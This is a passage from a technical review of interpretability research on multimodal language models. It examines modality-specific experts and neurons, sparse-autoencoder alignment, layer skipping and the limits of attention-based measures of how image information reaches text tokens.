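They also tested whether experts that specialize in a subject help the model answer questions about it. For each of six benchmarks of image-based problems, including chemistry and physics, they used related text to find the relevant experts in layers 6 to 42. Raising the router's scores for these experts increased average accuracy from 59.2% to 60.7%, while raising them for random experts lowered it to 56.3%. The gain depended on how well the text matched the benchmark. On MathVerse, which tests geometry and functions, experts found from arithmetic problems raised accuracy by only 0.25 points, compared with 1.9 for experts found from the benchmark's own text version. Extending the change to the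 early layers reduced the gain to half a point. However, extending it to those layers helped in Kimi-VL, which has 27 layers, so the boundary between early and middle layers depends on the model. These experiments suggest that subject experts in the middle layers contribute to the answers, but they don't show that the model needs its visual experts.

The late rise is harder to interpret than the early peak. Xu and colleagues suggest that late visual experts prepare modality-specific output, but Qwen3-VL outputs only text. In the last layer, an expert's output at an image position cannot affect the answer, because no later attention step can use it and the model predicts the next word from the last token. Training therefore does little to favor one expert over another for image tokens there. Experts a few layers earlier can still affect the answer through attention.

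In *MoEMB*, Cui, Mishra and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Qwen3.5 that they had fine-tuned to turn each image, video, document or text into a single vector for search. The model has 40 layers, and each layer sends a token to eight of its 256 experts. In the early layers, most active experts handled mainly vision or mainly text. This separation faded with depth as the different inputs increasingly shared a small set of experts.

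Their comparison also included different tasks. Routing changed with the type of input, but barely changed between tasks that used the same type of input. They used only 16 samples from each of ten categories, though they averaged over several sets of comparisons. They say that the specialisation emerged during fine-tuning, but their default recipe keeps the router's weights frozen, so much of the pattern probably came from the original model.

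### Image experts in the middle layers

Aria provides the main evidence against a simple divide between specialised early layers and shared middle ones. For each expert, Li and colleagues divided the share of image tokens that activate it by the share of text tokens that do, which corrects for unequal token counts. They found visually specialised experts in most of the 28 layers. In layers 4, 5 and 20, and in layers 14 to 17 in the middle of the network, a single expert specialised in natural images, videos and PDF pages.

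The ratio can exaggerate the role of a rarely used expert. If the router sends an expert 1 in 200 image tokens and 1 in 10,000 text tokens, its ratio is 50, the highest value the study's plot displays, even though it processes very few of the image tokens.

A middle layer can contain a few image experts and still have a low average specialisation. If one of 64 experts received only images and the rest received an even mix, the layer would score 0.016 on the measure that Shukor and colleagues use. Aria therefore shows that image specialisation persists in the middle layers, but it could still be weaker there than near the input.

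Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, also found experts with strong modality preferences across the layers of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. They sampled 3,840 tokens each from images and text, which avoids the imbalance problem. Text made up only 0 to 5% of the load for 462 of the model's 6,144 experts (7.5%). There was a second, milder peak at a text share of 60 to 65%, with 433 experts.

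The second peak could appear without text specialists. If image specialists took 40% of the image load and no text, the remaining experts would have an average text share of $1/(1 + 0.6)$, or 62.5%, even if the router treated the two modalities alike when choosing among them. The image datasets contained flowers and tissue slides, while the text datasets contained legal and medical questions, so some preferences may reflect subject rather than modality. These counts also combine all the layers, so they measure how common image experts are but not which layers contain most of them.

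Marsili and colleagues also found two peaks in Gemma 4, but most experts in Kimi-VL had no strong preference. They suggest that Kimi-VL has too few experts to specialise, with 64 per layer compared with Gemma 4's 128. This can't be the whole explanation, because Aria also has 64 routed experts per layer and Shukor and colleagues' model has only eight. Strict load balancing is also an unlikely cause, because Kimi-VL's balancing method leaves its experts relatively free to specialise.

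### Experts as groups of neurons

In *Exploiting Mixture-of-Experts Redundancy Unlocks Multi-modal Generative Abilities*, Dutt, Hanspal and colleagues (2025) trained a version of LLaMA-2 to generate images from text. Its experts were groups of neurons from the original model, in which each layer's 11,008 neurons had already been randomly divided into 16 experts of 688. In the first layer, the experts that received the most image tokens were among those that received the fewest text tokens. The same pattern appeared in the last layer, and a weaker one appeared in the middle layer they plotted.

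This result depended on the training setup, which added small trainable matrices to the attention step and applied them only to image tokens. When the matrices were applied to text as well, the router in the first layer often sent both image and text tokens to the same five experts. Dividing a network into experts therefore does not automatically separate the modalities in early layers, and the image-only matrices may have made the two kinds of token easier for the router to distinguish.

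The routing studies moderately support the claim that early layers separate images from text more than middle layers do. The rise near the output also resembles *MINER*'s profile, which has a small group of neurons in the last layers. The rise fits less well with *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, which found few visual or text neurons in deep layers.

Routing is stronger evidence for the presence of specialised neurons than for their absence. A neuron can be active only on tokens that reach its expert, so if an expert receives almost only image tokens, its neurons will be active mainly on images. But if an expert receives an even mix, half its neurons could respond only to images and the other half only to text. A low score in the middle layers therefore doesn't mean that the neurons there respond to both modalities. Counting modality-specific neurons inside the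 experts of one model would show whether they follow the same depth pattern as the routing.

Differences in training also limit the comparison. The model with the clearest profile, from Shukor and colleagues, has no image encoder and wasn't first trained on text alone. Its first layers receive image patches after a single linear step, so they may do work that the encoder does in Qwen2-VL. The lack of an encoder can't fully explain early separation, because Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 have encoders and show it too. But these two models come from the same developer, so they are not fully independent evidence about multimodal models in general.

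As with neurons, some of the separation could appear even with random weights. Repeating the counts with a random router would test this. A routing preference also doesn't prove that the model depends on the preferred experts. Switching off the image experts one layer at a time would test whether it does.

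## Explaining why specialisation is strongest in the first layers

Neuron counts and expert routing both show much of the specialisation near the input. Huang and colleagues describe patterns there similar to those in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, but interpret them in the opposite way.

### Two opposite readings

Huang and colleagues believe that the modalities "primarily converge in the lower layers". They infer this from the location of the neurons they identified and from its agreement with *From Redundancy to Relevance* (2024), which found the interaction between image and text in the early layers. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* suggests instead that the early and middle layers process each modality separately, and that multi-modal neurons in the deep layers then combine the two.

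"Converge" could mean that information from the image reaches the text tokens, or that a picture and its description come to have similar vectors. In either sense, Huang and colleagues' reading predicts that image tokens need processing in the early layers. The rival reading predicts that a picture and its description have dissimilar vectors at first and similar ones later. It also implies that the early layers process image tokens in a useful way, since visual neurons would otherwise serve little purpose there.

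Both readings predict harm if image tokens skip the early layers. But in three models that researchers tested in 2026, image tokens could skip the first six layers with little harm. This result, described below, counts against both readings and gives more reason to consider other explanations of the early peak.

### Do image vectors need translating?

The projector doesn't have to put image vectors near word vectors. The early layers may contain visual neurons because these layers translate the image into features that the language model already uses. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, measured the layer at which image vectors start to resemble text vectors.

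Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector $x$ from the residual stream as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_k f_k(x)\,d_k .$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector. The dictionary has many more directions $d_k$, called features, than $x$ has entries. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing $x$ and penalises it for using many features at once, so nearly all the weights $f_k(x)$ are zero for any one token. A token in a sentence about a cat on a sofa might have a large weight on a "cats" feature and a small weight on a "furniture" feature. If a dictionary learned only from text also describes an image vector well, that vector consists of features the model uses for text.

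Venhoff and colleagues connected the image encoder CLIP to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model with 26 layers, and trained only a linear projector between them. The language model stayed frozen, so they could use autoencoders that already existed for it. At each layer they measured:

- the squared distance between each image vector and its reconstruction;
- the share of the dictionary's features that each image vector activated;
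- how often GPT-4o found that the description of one of the three most active features matched something in the picture.

All three measures converged around layer 18. In earlier layers, the autoencoders reconstructed image vectors poorly, using many features whose descriptions seldom fitted the picture. Some of the early reconstruction error could simply be due to long image vectors, because doubling the length of a vector and of its reconstruction quadruples the squared distance between them. The match with descriptions is less affected by vector length.

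*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated these measurements with more models. In the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2, image vectors again came to resemble text only in late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they never did, and both reconstruction error and the number of active features stayed high throughout the network.

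Kravets and colleagues then added the reconstruction error to the projector's training loss. With this extra term, image vectors matched the text features from the first layer in every model, including Llama. The features also affected the answers. Adding a "dog" feature to the patches that showed a cat on a couch made the model describe a dog on a couch. On a scale from 0 to 2, such replacements scored 1.46 with the small Gemma model and the image encoder DINOv2, compared with 0.06 when the projector was trained without the extra term.

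These results count against the idea that early layers have to do the translating, because a single linear layer can place image vectors among the text features if it is trained to. The extra term improved most but not all of Llama's benchmark scores, so the model could evidently use image vectors that were poorly represented in its text dictionary.

#### Text may be catching up with the image

A late match could also arise because an autoencoder for layer 3 learns what text looks like at layer 3, when words have absorbed little of their context. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared each image vector with text vectors from eight layers, collected by running about three million captions through the language model. They trained nine combinations of image encoder and language model, again changing only the projector.

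Image vectors at the input were mostly closest to text vectors from the middle layers. With OLMo-7B and the encoder SigLIP, most of the nearest text vectors came from layer 8. With Qwen2-7B and SigLIP, most came from layer 16, whichever layer the image vector was taken from. The image vectors changed very little through the network. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap, and they also found it in six finished models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, which *MINER* studied.

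If an image vector resembled layer-16 text, an autoencoder for layer 3 would reconstruct it poorly and one for layer 16 would reconstruct it well, even if the vector never changed. Venhoff and colleagues may therefore have measured text representations becoming more like image representations in later layers.

I would not lean too hard on the exact layers, since eight reference layers give a coarse scale.

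In a note added in November 2026, Krojer and colleagues report that in three of the six finished models, including Qwen2-VL, a few text vectors were the nearest neighbours of most image vectors, whatever the picture showed. They corrected their interpretability scores for this, but the same problem could affect the comparison between layers.

#### Different places, same directions

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, seem to contradict the finding that text and images align late. They took the vector for a written concept, such as "Jupiter", at a given layer of Gemma 3 and adjusted the pixels of an image until the image's vector pointed the same way. At layer 1, more than half of the resulting images had recognisable features of the intended animal, activity or season.

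Both findings can be true. Suppose the vectors for pictures of a cat and a dog are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the vectors for the words are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The pictures are far from the words, so a dictionary of text features would reconstruct the pictures badly. But the difference between cat and dog is (0, 2) in both modalities, so a method that compares only concept directions would show good agreement.

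This also suggests why neurons near the input might look specialised without translating anything, since even neurons with random weights can look specialised. There is good evidence that image vectors start in a different region from word vectors, but little evidence that early layers must move them out of that region before the model can use them.

### Text has to be put together first

LLaVA-1.5 splits text into pieces that can be smaller than a word. "Doughnuts" becomes "d", "ough", "n" and "uts", none of which relates to food. Attention has to carry information from the earlier pieces to the last one before a neuron there can respond to the whole word. Image patches don't need this step because they have already exchanged information in the encoder's 24 layers.

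*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) looked for this difference in a small study of PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers. At the input, the nearest neighbours of words such as "ocean" and "philosophy" were mostly variants of the same word, with no real synonyms. The nearest neighbours of an image patch already showed related things, though the researchers picked the patches by hand. At layer 7, the text vectors changed sharply and the image vectors hardly at all.

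They also overwrote the vectors in layers 15 to 17 with the same tokens' vectors from layers 2 to 4. This changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of only 0.20 for image tokens and 34.23 for text tokens, where 0 means no change. The comparison is uneven because the text tokens include the last one, from which the model predicts the next word. Overwriting that token's vector in the final layer directly changes the prediction, whereas an image token's vector can no longer affect it after that layer. Putting early image vectors into the middle layers, where they can still influence later text tokens, had a larger effect of 0.89.

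#### Skipping layers

Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*. They let image tokens skip a range of layers by copying their vectors unchanged from the start of the range to its end. Text tokens still went through every layer but could not attend to the image within the range. The main results cover LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters), LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 (4 billion) and InternVL2 (8 billion), on 2,000 questions from each of six benchmarks.

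A scaled score of 1 equals the intact model's score, and 0 equals the score of a model with no access to the image. For example, LLaVA-1.5 scores 61.9 on the GQA benchmark with the image and 39.1 without it, so a scaled score of 0.9 would correspond to about 59.6.

When image tokens skipped the first six layers, all three models kept an average above 0.9. Performance fell to the level of a model without the image only when the tokens skipped about half the network. Palacios and colleagues also moved a window of five skipped layers through each model. Skipping layers did the most damage around layer 8 in LLaVA-1.5, layer 12 in InternVL2 and layer 16 in OneVision, and did no harm at either end of the network.

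The results for text were very different. On six text-only benchmarks, skipping a few of the first layers reduced scores to nearly random. Skipping a small group of layers did little damage only in the second half of the network. Palacios and colleagues connect this to a 2022 observation by Elhage, Hume and colleagues that early layers join pieces of words into words and phrases.

That account is plausible, but the text test is harsher than the image test because every token in the text-only runs skips the layers, including the one that produces the answer. A fairer test would replace the picture with a written caption and let only the caption's tokens skip the layers, while the question passes through the network as usual.

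In some models, early layers create extreme values on the first token, and losing these values could be another reason for the collapse. Skipping early layers for all text tokens would remove them, while skipping only for image tokens leaves them in place. Skipping for every text token except the first would show how much of the collapse comes from losing them.

#### What this leaves unexplained

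Word assembly explains why the early layers would have text neurons but not why they would have visual neurons, and LLaVA-1.5 has many of both there. In the same model, image tokens can skip the first six layers and the model loses less than a tenth of the benefit it gets from the image. The visual neurons in those layers therefore probably respond to images without contributing much to the answer.

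Neither of the two readings is fully supported. In these three models, the text tokens need little from the image in the first six layers, which is evidence against early convergence. However, "lower layers" is a loose term that might include layer 8 of LLaVA-1.5's 32, though not layer 16 of OneVision's 36.

The idea of separate processing fits the evidence well for text but less well for images, at least at the very start of the network. Slightly later layers in OneVision give it some support. A comparison with runs that only blocked attention suggests that layers 6 to 12 process image tokens before the text tokens use them.

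### Shared meanings in the middle layers

Specialisation may also peak early partly because the middle layers need fewer neurons specific to one modality, if they represent what a picture or sentence is about regardless of its form.

Palacios and colleagues tested this with pictures from seven classification datasets. Each question offered ten classes as lettered options, and the letters varied, so "dog" could be A in one question and B in the next. At each layer, they checked whether questions with similar vectors at the last token had the same class. In LLaVA-1.5 this agreement peaked at about 0.9 in layer 12. In later layers the vectors grouped by answer letter instead, and agreement on the class fell below 0.4. The other two models peaked at layers 16 and 20, about halfway through.

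To compare the modalities directly, they asked the same question once with a picture and once with a caption in its place. For each of $N$ questions, they found its nearest neighbour among the picture versions and recorded that neighbour's rank among the caption versions. They then divided the average rank $\bar{r}$ by $N/2$, roughly the rank that chance would give:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{r}}{N/2} .$$

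The result is close to 0 if the neighbours agree and about 1 if they are unrelated. With 3,000 questions, a value of 0.33 means the nearest neighbour in one version ranks about 500th in the other.

Training on instructions about images brought the two versions closest together in the middle of the network, between layers 6 and 13 in LLaVA-1.5 and around layers 16 to 22 in OneVision. These vectors come from the last token of the prompt, which is a text token. They show that the model reaches a similar state whether it got the facts from a picture or a caption, but not that image tokens and caption tokens have similar vectors.

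A separate measurement in LLaVA-1.5 compared the average vector of the later image tokens with that of the caption's tokens. The values are averaged over both directions, and lower values again mean closer agreement.

| Layers (same for image and caption) | Before instruction training | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 6–17 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 18–32 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Training changed agreement most in the middle layers, but agreement was by far the closest in the late layers, both before and after training. For the image tokens themselves, this is more like the late alignment in Gemma than alignment in the middle layers. It can still be consistent with Krojer and colleagues' finding that image vectors barely change. If all image vectors share a large common part, each one can stay almost the same overall while the small differences between pictures change.

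#### Training only the middle layers

Palacios and colleagues also repeated the instruction training of LLaVA-1.5 but updated only the projector and layers 6 to 16. The resulting model reached 98.9% of the fully trained model's score, averaged over 20 benchmarks. Training the other 21 layers instead, nearly twice as many, gave 93.7%. In OneVision, training the middle half of the layers gave 100.4%, and training the outer half gave 98.0%. The advantage of training the middle layers tended to be larger on benchmarks where the models depended more on the picture.

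In LLaVA-1.5, training the outer layers also reduced text performance. The model's score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, dropped to 41.9, compared with 60.5 after full training and 61.4 after training only the middle layers. OneVision showed no similar drop, and its text scores were practically the same in all three cases. The LLaVA-1.5 result therefore doesn't establish that training on images disrupts delicate text processing in the outer layers.

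These experiments show where changing the model helps, which may differ from where it processes images. A layer could do essential work on image tokens with its existing weights. Still, LLaVA-1.5 can evidently use images well without its first six layers learning anything new about them.

An easy test would be to count the visual neurons in the version whose first six layers never changed. If there are as many as in the fully trained model, the early visual neurons come from the original text network and the projector, and training on images didn't create them.

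The idea that middle layers represent meanings shared across modalities explains expert routing better than it explains the neuron counts. Experts in several models specialise less in the middle layers, as expected. In LLaVA-1.5, however, visual and text neurons are still frequent in the middle layers, and multi-modal neurons become common only in the deep layers. The middle layers may produce shared meanings at the last token while their neurons still respond differently to image and word tokens.

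### If image tokens can skip these layers, why does masking them do harm?

Switching off 2% of Qwen2-VL's neurons, most of them in shallow layers, cut its average score by more than half. This is puzzling if image tokens hardly need the first layers. Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be right.

The most likely explanation is that the masks mainly damage the processing of text. Huang and colleagues switched off the neurons for text, special tokens and images together, at every token. When image tokens skip a layer, by contrast, the model still processes the question in full. The strongest masks also lowered accuracy on the text-only MMLU, so they clearly hurt text processing. Masking only the "image" neurons wouldn't avoid this, because some of them may be just as important for text.

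Damage to text processing could also explain the effect of the mask based on COCO captions, even though that mask ruined the model's captions and did much less harm on MMLU. Every captioning example used the same prompt, so the text neurons that this mask removed were those most active on that prompt.

Skipping a layer also disrupts the model less than masking some of the layer's neurons. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to some coordinate of a token's vector and another subtracts 5. Skipping the layer removes both and leaves the coordinate correct, while masking only the first makes it 5 too low. Image vectors change little between layers, so copying them forward gives later layers roughly the input they would normally receive. Masking can give them inputs that never occurred in training.

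Shanbhag and colleagues' measurements are compatible with this in Qwen2-VL. In the 2-billion-parameter version, the feed-forward blocks' additions to image tokens rise slightly in the very first layers and strongly in the last ones. So the early neurons add something to image vectors, although larger additions could also have inflated *MINER*'s scores for those layers.

The harm may instead come from somewhat deeper neurons. Palacios and colleagues found that image tokens depend heavily on layers just past the sixth, which may still count as shallow. A mask concentrated in the first ten layers could cover both kinds of neuron. Masking a few neurons that the whole model depends on, such as those that produce the extreme values on the first token, could cause the same harm in any layer.

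The two experiments also used different models and tasks. Palacios and colleagues did not test Qwen2-VL, and none of their six benchmarks is mainly about reading small text in photographs, as TextVQA is. Early layers might matter more for reading a licence plate than for identifying the colour of a car.

One experiment could distinguish between the main candidate explanations by applying different parts of a single mask for Qwen2-VL and comparing the results on the same questions about images.

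| What changes | If damage to text is the cause | If broken image vectors are the cause | If deeper neurons are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask in the first six layers, at image tokens only | Little harm | Severe harm | Little harm |
| Mask in the first six layers, at text and special tokens only | Severe harm | Little harm | Little harm |
| Mask in all later layers, at every token | Little harm | Little harm | Severe harm |
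| Image tokens skip the first six layers | Little harm | Little harm | Little harm |

The experiment in the last row tests whether the result from the other three models holds for Qwen2-VL. If skipping were harmful there, the puzzle would disappear, and there would be stronger evidence that the model's early layers process images. Running the experiment in the second row with the first token exempt from the mask would also show whether the damage to text is widespread or comes from that one position.

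## Measuring with attention how much information leaves a token set

Huang and colleagues tried to measure, from attention weights, how much of a photograph's information reaches the text tokens. Switching off neurons doesn't measure this, because it only shows which neurons a model depends on. They hypothesized that most of the information in a token set stays there through the layers, and only a small part related to the question moves to other sets.

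### An assumption that returns as a finding

Their licence-plate example shows that an answer may need little of the picture. The model could still transfer information about the whole scene to the question tokens and use little of it later.

The word "stays" is also ambiguous, because attention copies information without removing the original. The image positions could keep nearly all the information about the photograph even if the text tokens had received a copy of it all. The neuron scores depend on how much the text tokens receive.

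The scoring method relies on the hypothesis that Huang and colleagues then tested. Using the video questions of MSVD-QA, they added up the attention within token sets and the attention between them. The total within sets was much larger, which they took as support for the hypothesis.

They ran the test with the neurons found on MSVD-QA switched off, and they had selected those neurons by assuming the hypothesis. The test isn't strictly circular, since the totals don't depend directly on the neuron scores. But switching off those neurons made the model much worse at these questions and may also have reduced the attention between sets, so it would have been better to measure this in the intact model. They acknowledge that key information passes between token sets and that their method has trouble capturing it.

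### 576 image tokens and 40 text tokens

A larger problem is that the total attention within sets can be high whatever the model does. Suppose an input has 576 image tokens followed by 40 text tokens, and every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. Each token's weights sum to 1, so the weights for the whole input sum to 616.

Under the causal mask, the image tokens can attend only to each other, so all 576 of their units stay in the set. The $k$-th text token can attend to 576 image tokens and $k$ text tokens. Together, the text tokens give the image

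$$\sum_{k=1}^{40}\frac{576}{576+k} \approx 38.6$$

units and keep 1.4 for themselves.

| Attention from | To image tokens | To text tokens | Share within the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 image tokens | 576 | 0 | 100% |
| 40 text tokens | 38.6 | 1.4 | 3% |
| All 616 tokens | 614.6 | 1.4 | 94% |

About 94% of all attention (577.4 of 616 units) stays within the token set it comes from, even though this model favors neither modality. However, about 97% of the text tokens' attention goes to the image.

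The total share of attention that stays within sets depends little on whether the text tokens attend to the image. It would be 93.5% if they attended only to the image and 100% if they did not attend to it at all, so a model that relies on the image would differ from one that doesn't by only 6.5 percentage points.

Videos make the range even narrower. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, counted 3,584 video tokens and about 35 text tokens per question for Qwen2.5-VL on another video benchmark. If all the text came after the video, at least 99% of the attention would stay within sets.

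In real inputs, Qwen2-VL's chat format puts special tokens, and usually a system prompt, before the video, so the video tokens can attend outside their set and the 99% minimum no longer holds. This attention brings information from the prompt to the video tokens, so it counts as attention between sets even though none of the video's content has left.

### Shares in each direction

It would be more informative to report the share of attention for each direction separately and compare it with an even spread. For attention from text to image, the even-spread baseline is

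$$B_{\text{text}\to\text{image}} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{text}}}\sum_{k=1}^{n_{\text{text}}}\frac{n_{\text{image}}}{n_{\text{image}}+k},$$

or about 97% in the example. If the text tokens in a real model gave the image 50% of their attention, that would be only about half the baseline, but half of their attention would still go to the other modality. The total within sets would be 97%, which reveals neither fact.

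Wu and colleagues report something close to this. They measure attention from the tokens of the answer, which can attend to the whole input, so the baseline is simply each modality's share of the input tokens. They also divide the average attention on a text token by the average on a non-text token. This ratio helps because a share with a baseline of 99% has almost no room to rise. Their results for two models on MMBench-Video were:

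| Model and layers | Share of attention on the video | Attention per text token, relative to a video token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first two | 91% | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, middle two | 58% | 74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, last two | 55% | 87 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B, first two | 89% | 19 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B, middle two | 53% | 140 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B, last two | 51% | 158 |

Video makes up about 99% of the input tokens in both models. At every depth measured, it gets more than half of the answer tokens' attention to the input, though less than an even spread across tokens would give it, especially in the later layers. Since the answer tokens are text, most of their attention to the input goes to the other modality.

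The evidence for LLaVA-1.5 is less consistent. Wu and colleagues report in their appendix that the image's share of attention falls from 83% in the first two layers to 41% in the middle two and 28% in the last two. The 83% figure implies that text in the first two layers gets almost exactly the share it would get if attention were spread evenly over all tokens, but their main results put it at 1.55 times that share. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) had measured the same model on 1,000 pairs of images and prompts. From the third layer on, the system prompt alone took 85% of the answer tokens' attention, leaving at most 15% for the image, the question and the earlier part of the answer together. Different tasks may explain some of the gap, since Wu and colleagues used exam questions and Chen and colleagues included captions.

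The system prompt comes before the image and the question, so it contains no information about either. If it counts as text, attention from the answer to the system prompt counts as attention within a set. If some of it counts as special tokens, as in Huang and colleagues' labels, part of that attention counts as passing between sets.

#### How realistic is an even spread?

*LLaVA-Mini* reports that attention to the image tokens is fairly even in the early layers of LLaVA models, so the worked example is plausible there. Attention can be very concentrated in other cases. *DRAMA* (2026) examines multimodal diffusion models, which refine many output tokens together instead of generating them one by one. The top 1% of image tokens received about 47% of the attention, both from output tokens to the image and among image tokens.

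An even spread also assumes that a modality with more tokens gets proportionally more attention. Wu and colleagues tested this in Qwen2-Audio by repeating the audio tokens, which adds tokens but almost no information. In the last two layers, the ratio of attention per text token to attention per audio token rose from 1.16 to 6.73 with five copies and 8.70 with ten. The ratio would have stayed the same if attention followed the number of tokens, and risen fivefold and tenfold if the recording's total attention had stayed fixed relative to the text's. The result is much closer to the second case. Reports should therefore give the raw share next to the baseline, because the baseline depends heavily on how many tokens the encoder produces.

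### Attention weight is not information moved

Even the right share of attention can be misleading, because token $i$ receives the vector $A_{ij}v_j$ from token $j$, and a large weight adds little if $v_j$ is short. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 adds twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

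Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead,

$$\|A_{ij}v_j\| = A_{ij}\,\|v_j\| .$$

They tested it on BERT, an earlier text model, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. The markers that separate paragraphs received very large weights, but their vectors were short, so they contributed little. For these markers, the correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69. BERT could evidently collect almost nothing by putting a high weight on a separator.

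*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim et al., 2025) found that some image tokens, mostly in the background, also attract high attention weights whatever the text is about. These tokens, called attention sinks, add much less to the text tokens than other image tokens do. *VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao et al., 2025) found that such heavily attended image tokens have unusually short value vectors in LLaVA-1.5.

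Fan and colleagues compared two ways of choosing about ten image tokens to keep from the middle layers on. One kept the tokens that received the most attention from the last token, and the other kept those whose removal most changed the last token's attention output. On MM-Vet, a benchmark with longer answers, the model scored 25.4 with the first method and 31.9 with the second, compared with 31.2 when it kept all its image tokens. On GQA, where answers are short, the two methods differed by only one point.

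Vector length doesn't measure information either. Two long vectors can cancel out, and a vector that is the same for every picture contains no information about any particular one. To find out whether information about the picture has moved, a researcher has to change the picture or block the path the information would take, then check how the model's answer changes.

#### Image information that travels as text

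Attention between two text tokens can also carry image information. If the word "plate" attends to the licence plate in the image in one layer, and the last token attends to "plate" in the next, the second step counts as attention within the text set, although it may carry the number on the licence plate.

*Boosting Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Tokens Withdrawal for Rapid Inference* (2024) calls this "information migration". In one test, a model that could access the image only in its first 16 layers scored 1,872, compared with 971 for a model without the image. The later layers must have been using image information that was already in the text tokens. A total based on token positions would count all attention in those layers as text attending to text.

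#### How necessary is the largest part of the total?

In the worked example, attention among image tokens makes up 576 of the 616 units. In *SAISA*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 without this attention, though text tokens could still attend to the image. This version scored slightly higher than the standard model on all six benchmarks, for example 64.9 against 64.3 on the English version of MMBench.

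*Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* reports a less favourable result from a similar experiment. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, removing this attention lowered scores by 1.5 to 4.2 points, depending on the group of benchmarks. With 3 billion parameters, the loss reached 16.7 points on tasks involving reading text and charts. None of the benchmarks in Yuan and colleagues' comparison mainly tests reading text in images, which may explain part of the disagreement.

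Attention among image tokens can therefore matter, particularly in a small model, but its share of total attention is a poor measure of its importance. In the example, the picture can affect the answer only through the roughly 6% of attention that goes from text to image.

Some evidence also suggests that attention is a poor guide to when the image matters. Wu and colleagues sorted exam questions by how strongly LLaVA-1.5's attention favoured text tokens over image tokens. Removing the image cut accuracy from 30% to 10% in the group where attention favoured text most, and raised it from 15% to 20% in the group where it favoured text least. The accuracies are all multiples of five points, so each group may have had as few as 20 questions, and I wouldn't put much weight on the exact pattern.

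### The last token and the embedding plots

The same limits apply to the captioning test in which masking a modality's neurons reduced that modality's attention contribution to the last token. Huang and colleagues conclude from it that modality-specific neurons direct how key information reaches that token. But the last token's attention weights sum to one, so if one token set loses attention, another must gain it. The mask also changes the vectors of the tokens it affects, which changes how well they match the last token. A random mask with an equally large effect on those vectors might shift attention just as much.

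They also plotted token embeddings from VocalSound, a collection of laughs, coughs, sneezes and similar sounds. In deeper layers, the audio embeddings stretched towards those of the other modalities, which they call "semantic probing". The text embeddings changed from round clusters to strips, with the special tokens settling at one end ("semantic telomeres"). They suggest that the model aligns specific key information and leaves the rest of the audio space in place.

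The plots use t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional vectors on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. It does not reliably preserve the sizes and shapes of clusters or the distances between them, and the picture can change with the settings and the random starting point. A "tentacle" may therefore be a product of the layout. Even if the two groups do get closer, the plot can't show whether the audio moved towards the text or the reverse.

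The choice of data may explain some of the shapes. Every VocalSound example has the same prompt, so each word in it starts with the same vector in every sample, which would produce tight clusters. If the recording comes before the prompt, attention then mixes different sounds into those words and spreads the points into strips. The strips would then be a sign that audio information reaches the text tokens.

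Measurements in the full space are more reliable. In a LLaVA-type model built on Qwen2.5-3B, *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* compares each image token with the whole vocabulary. At the input, the closest words had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction, and were mostly unrelated to the picture. At the output, the words predicted from image positions often fitted the picture, such as "tail" and "belly" for parts of a cat. This supports a drift towards text, but the examples were hand-picked, and the input and output were measured differently. Applying one measure to all the tokens at every layer would show how large the drift is and where it happens.

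## Testing the flow between modalities by blocking it

Attention knockout blocks attention from chosen tokens to others in chosen layers. If the model uses information from the photograph that text tokens pick up in a particular layer, blocking their attention to the photograph there should make the answer worse. Unlike Huang and colleagues' attention sums, this method measures an effect on the answer. But blocking some attention also changes the remaining attention, and the disagreement over shallow layers is largely about how much that change contributes to the worse answers.

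### One knockout, step by step

Zhang and colleagues adapted the method from research on how text models recall facts. For each question about an image, the procedure is:

1. Run the intact model and record $p_1$, the probability of the word it gives as its answer.
2. Choose which tokens to cut off from which, for example the question from the image, and in which layers.
3. In those layers, set the match score $s_{ij}$ to $-\infty$ for every question token $i$ and image token $j$. The exponential of $-\infty$ is zero, so the weight $A_{ij}$ becomes zero too.
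4. Run the model again, record the new probability $p_2$ of the same word, and compute the relative change, $(p_2 - p_1)/p_1$.
5. Repeat with another range of layers.

The paper's formula has the two token sets reversed. As written, it stops image tokens from attending to question tokens, which the causal mask already does, so a knockout implemented this way would change nothing. The sentence below the formula gives the correct direction.

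A token's weights must still sum to one after step 3. If token $i$ gave a share $m_i$ of its attention to the blocked tokens, each of its remaining weights grows to

$$A'_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - m_i}.$$

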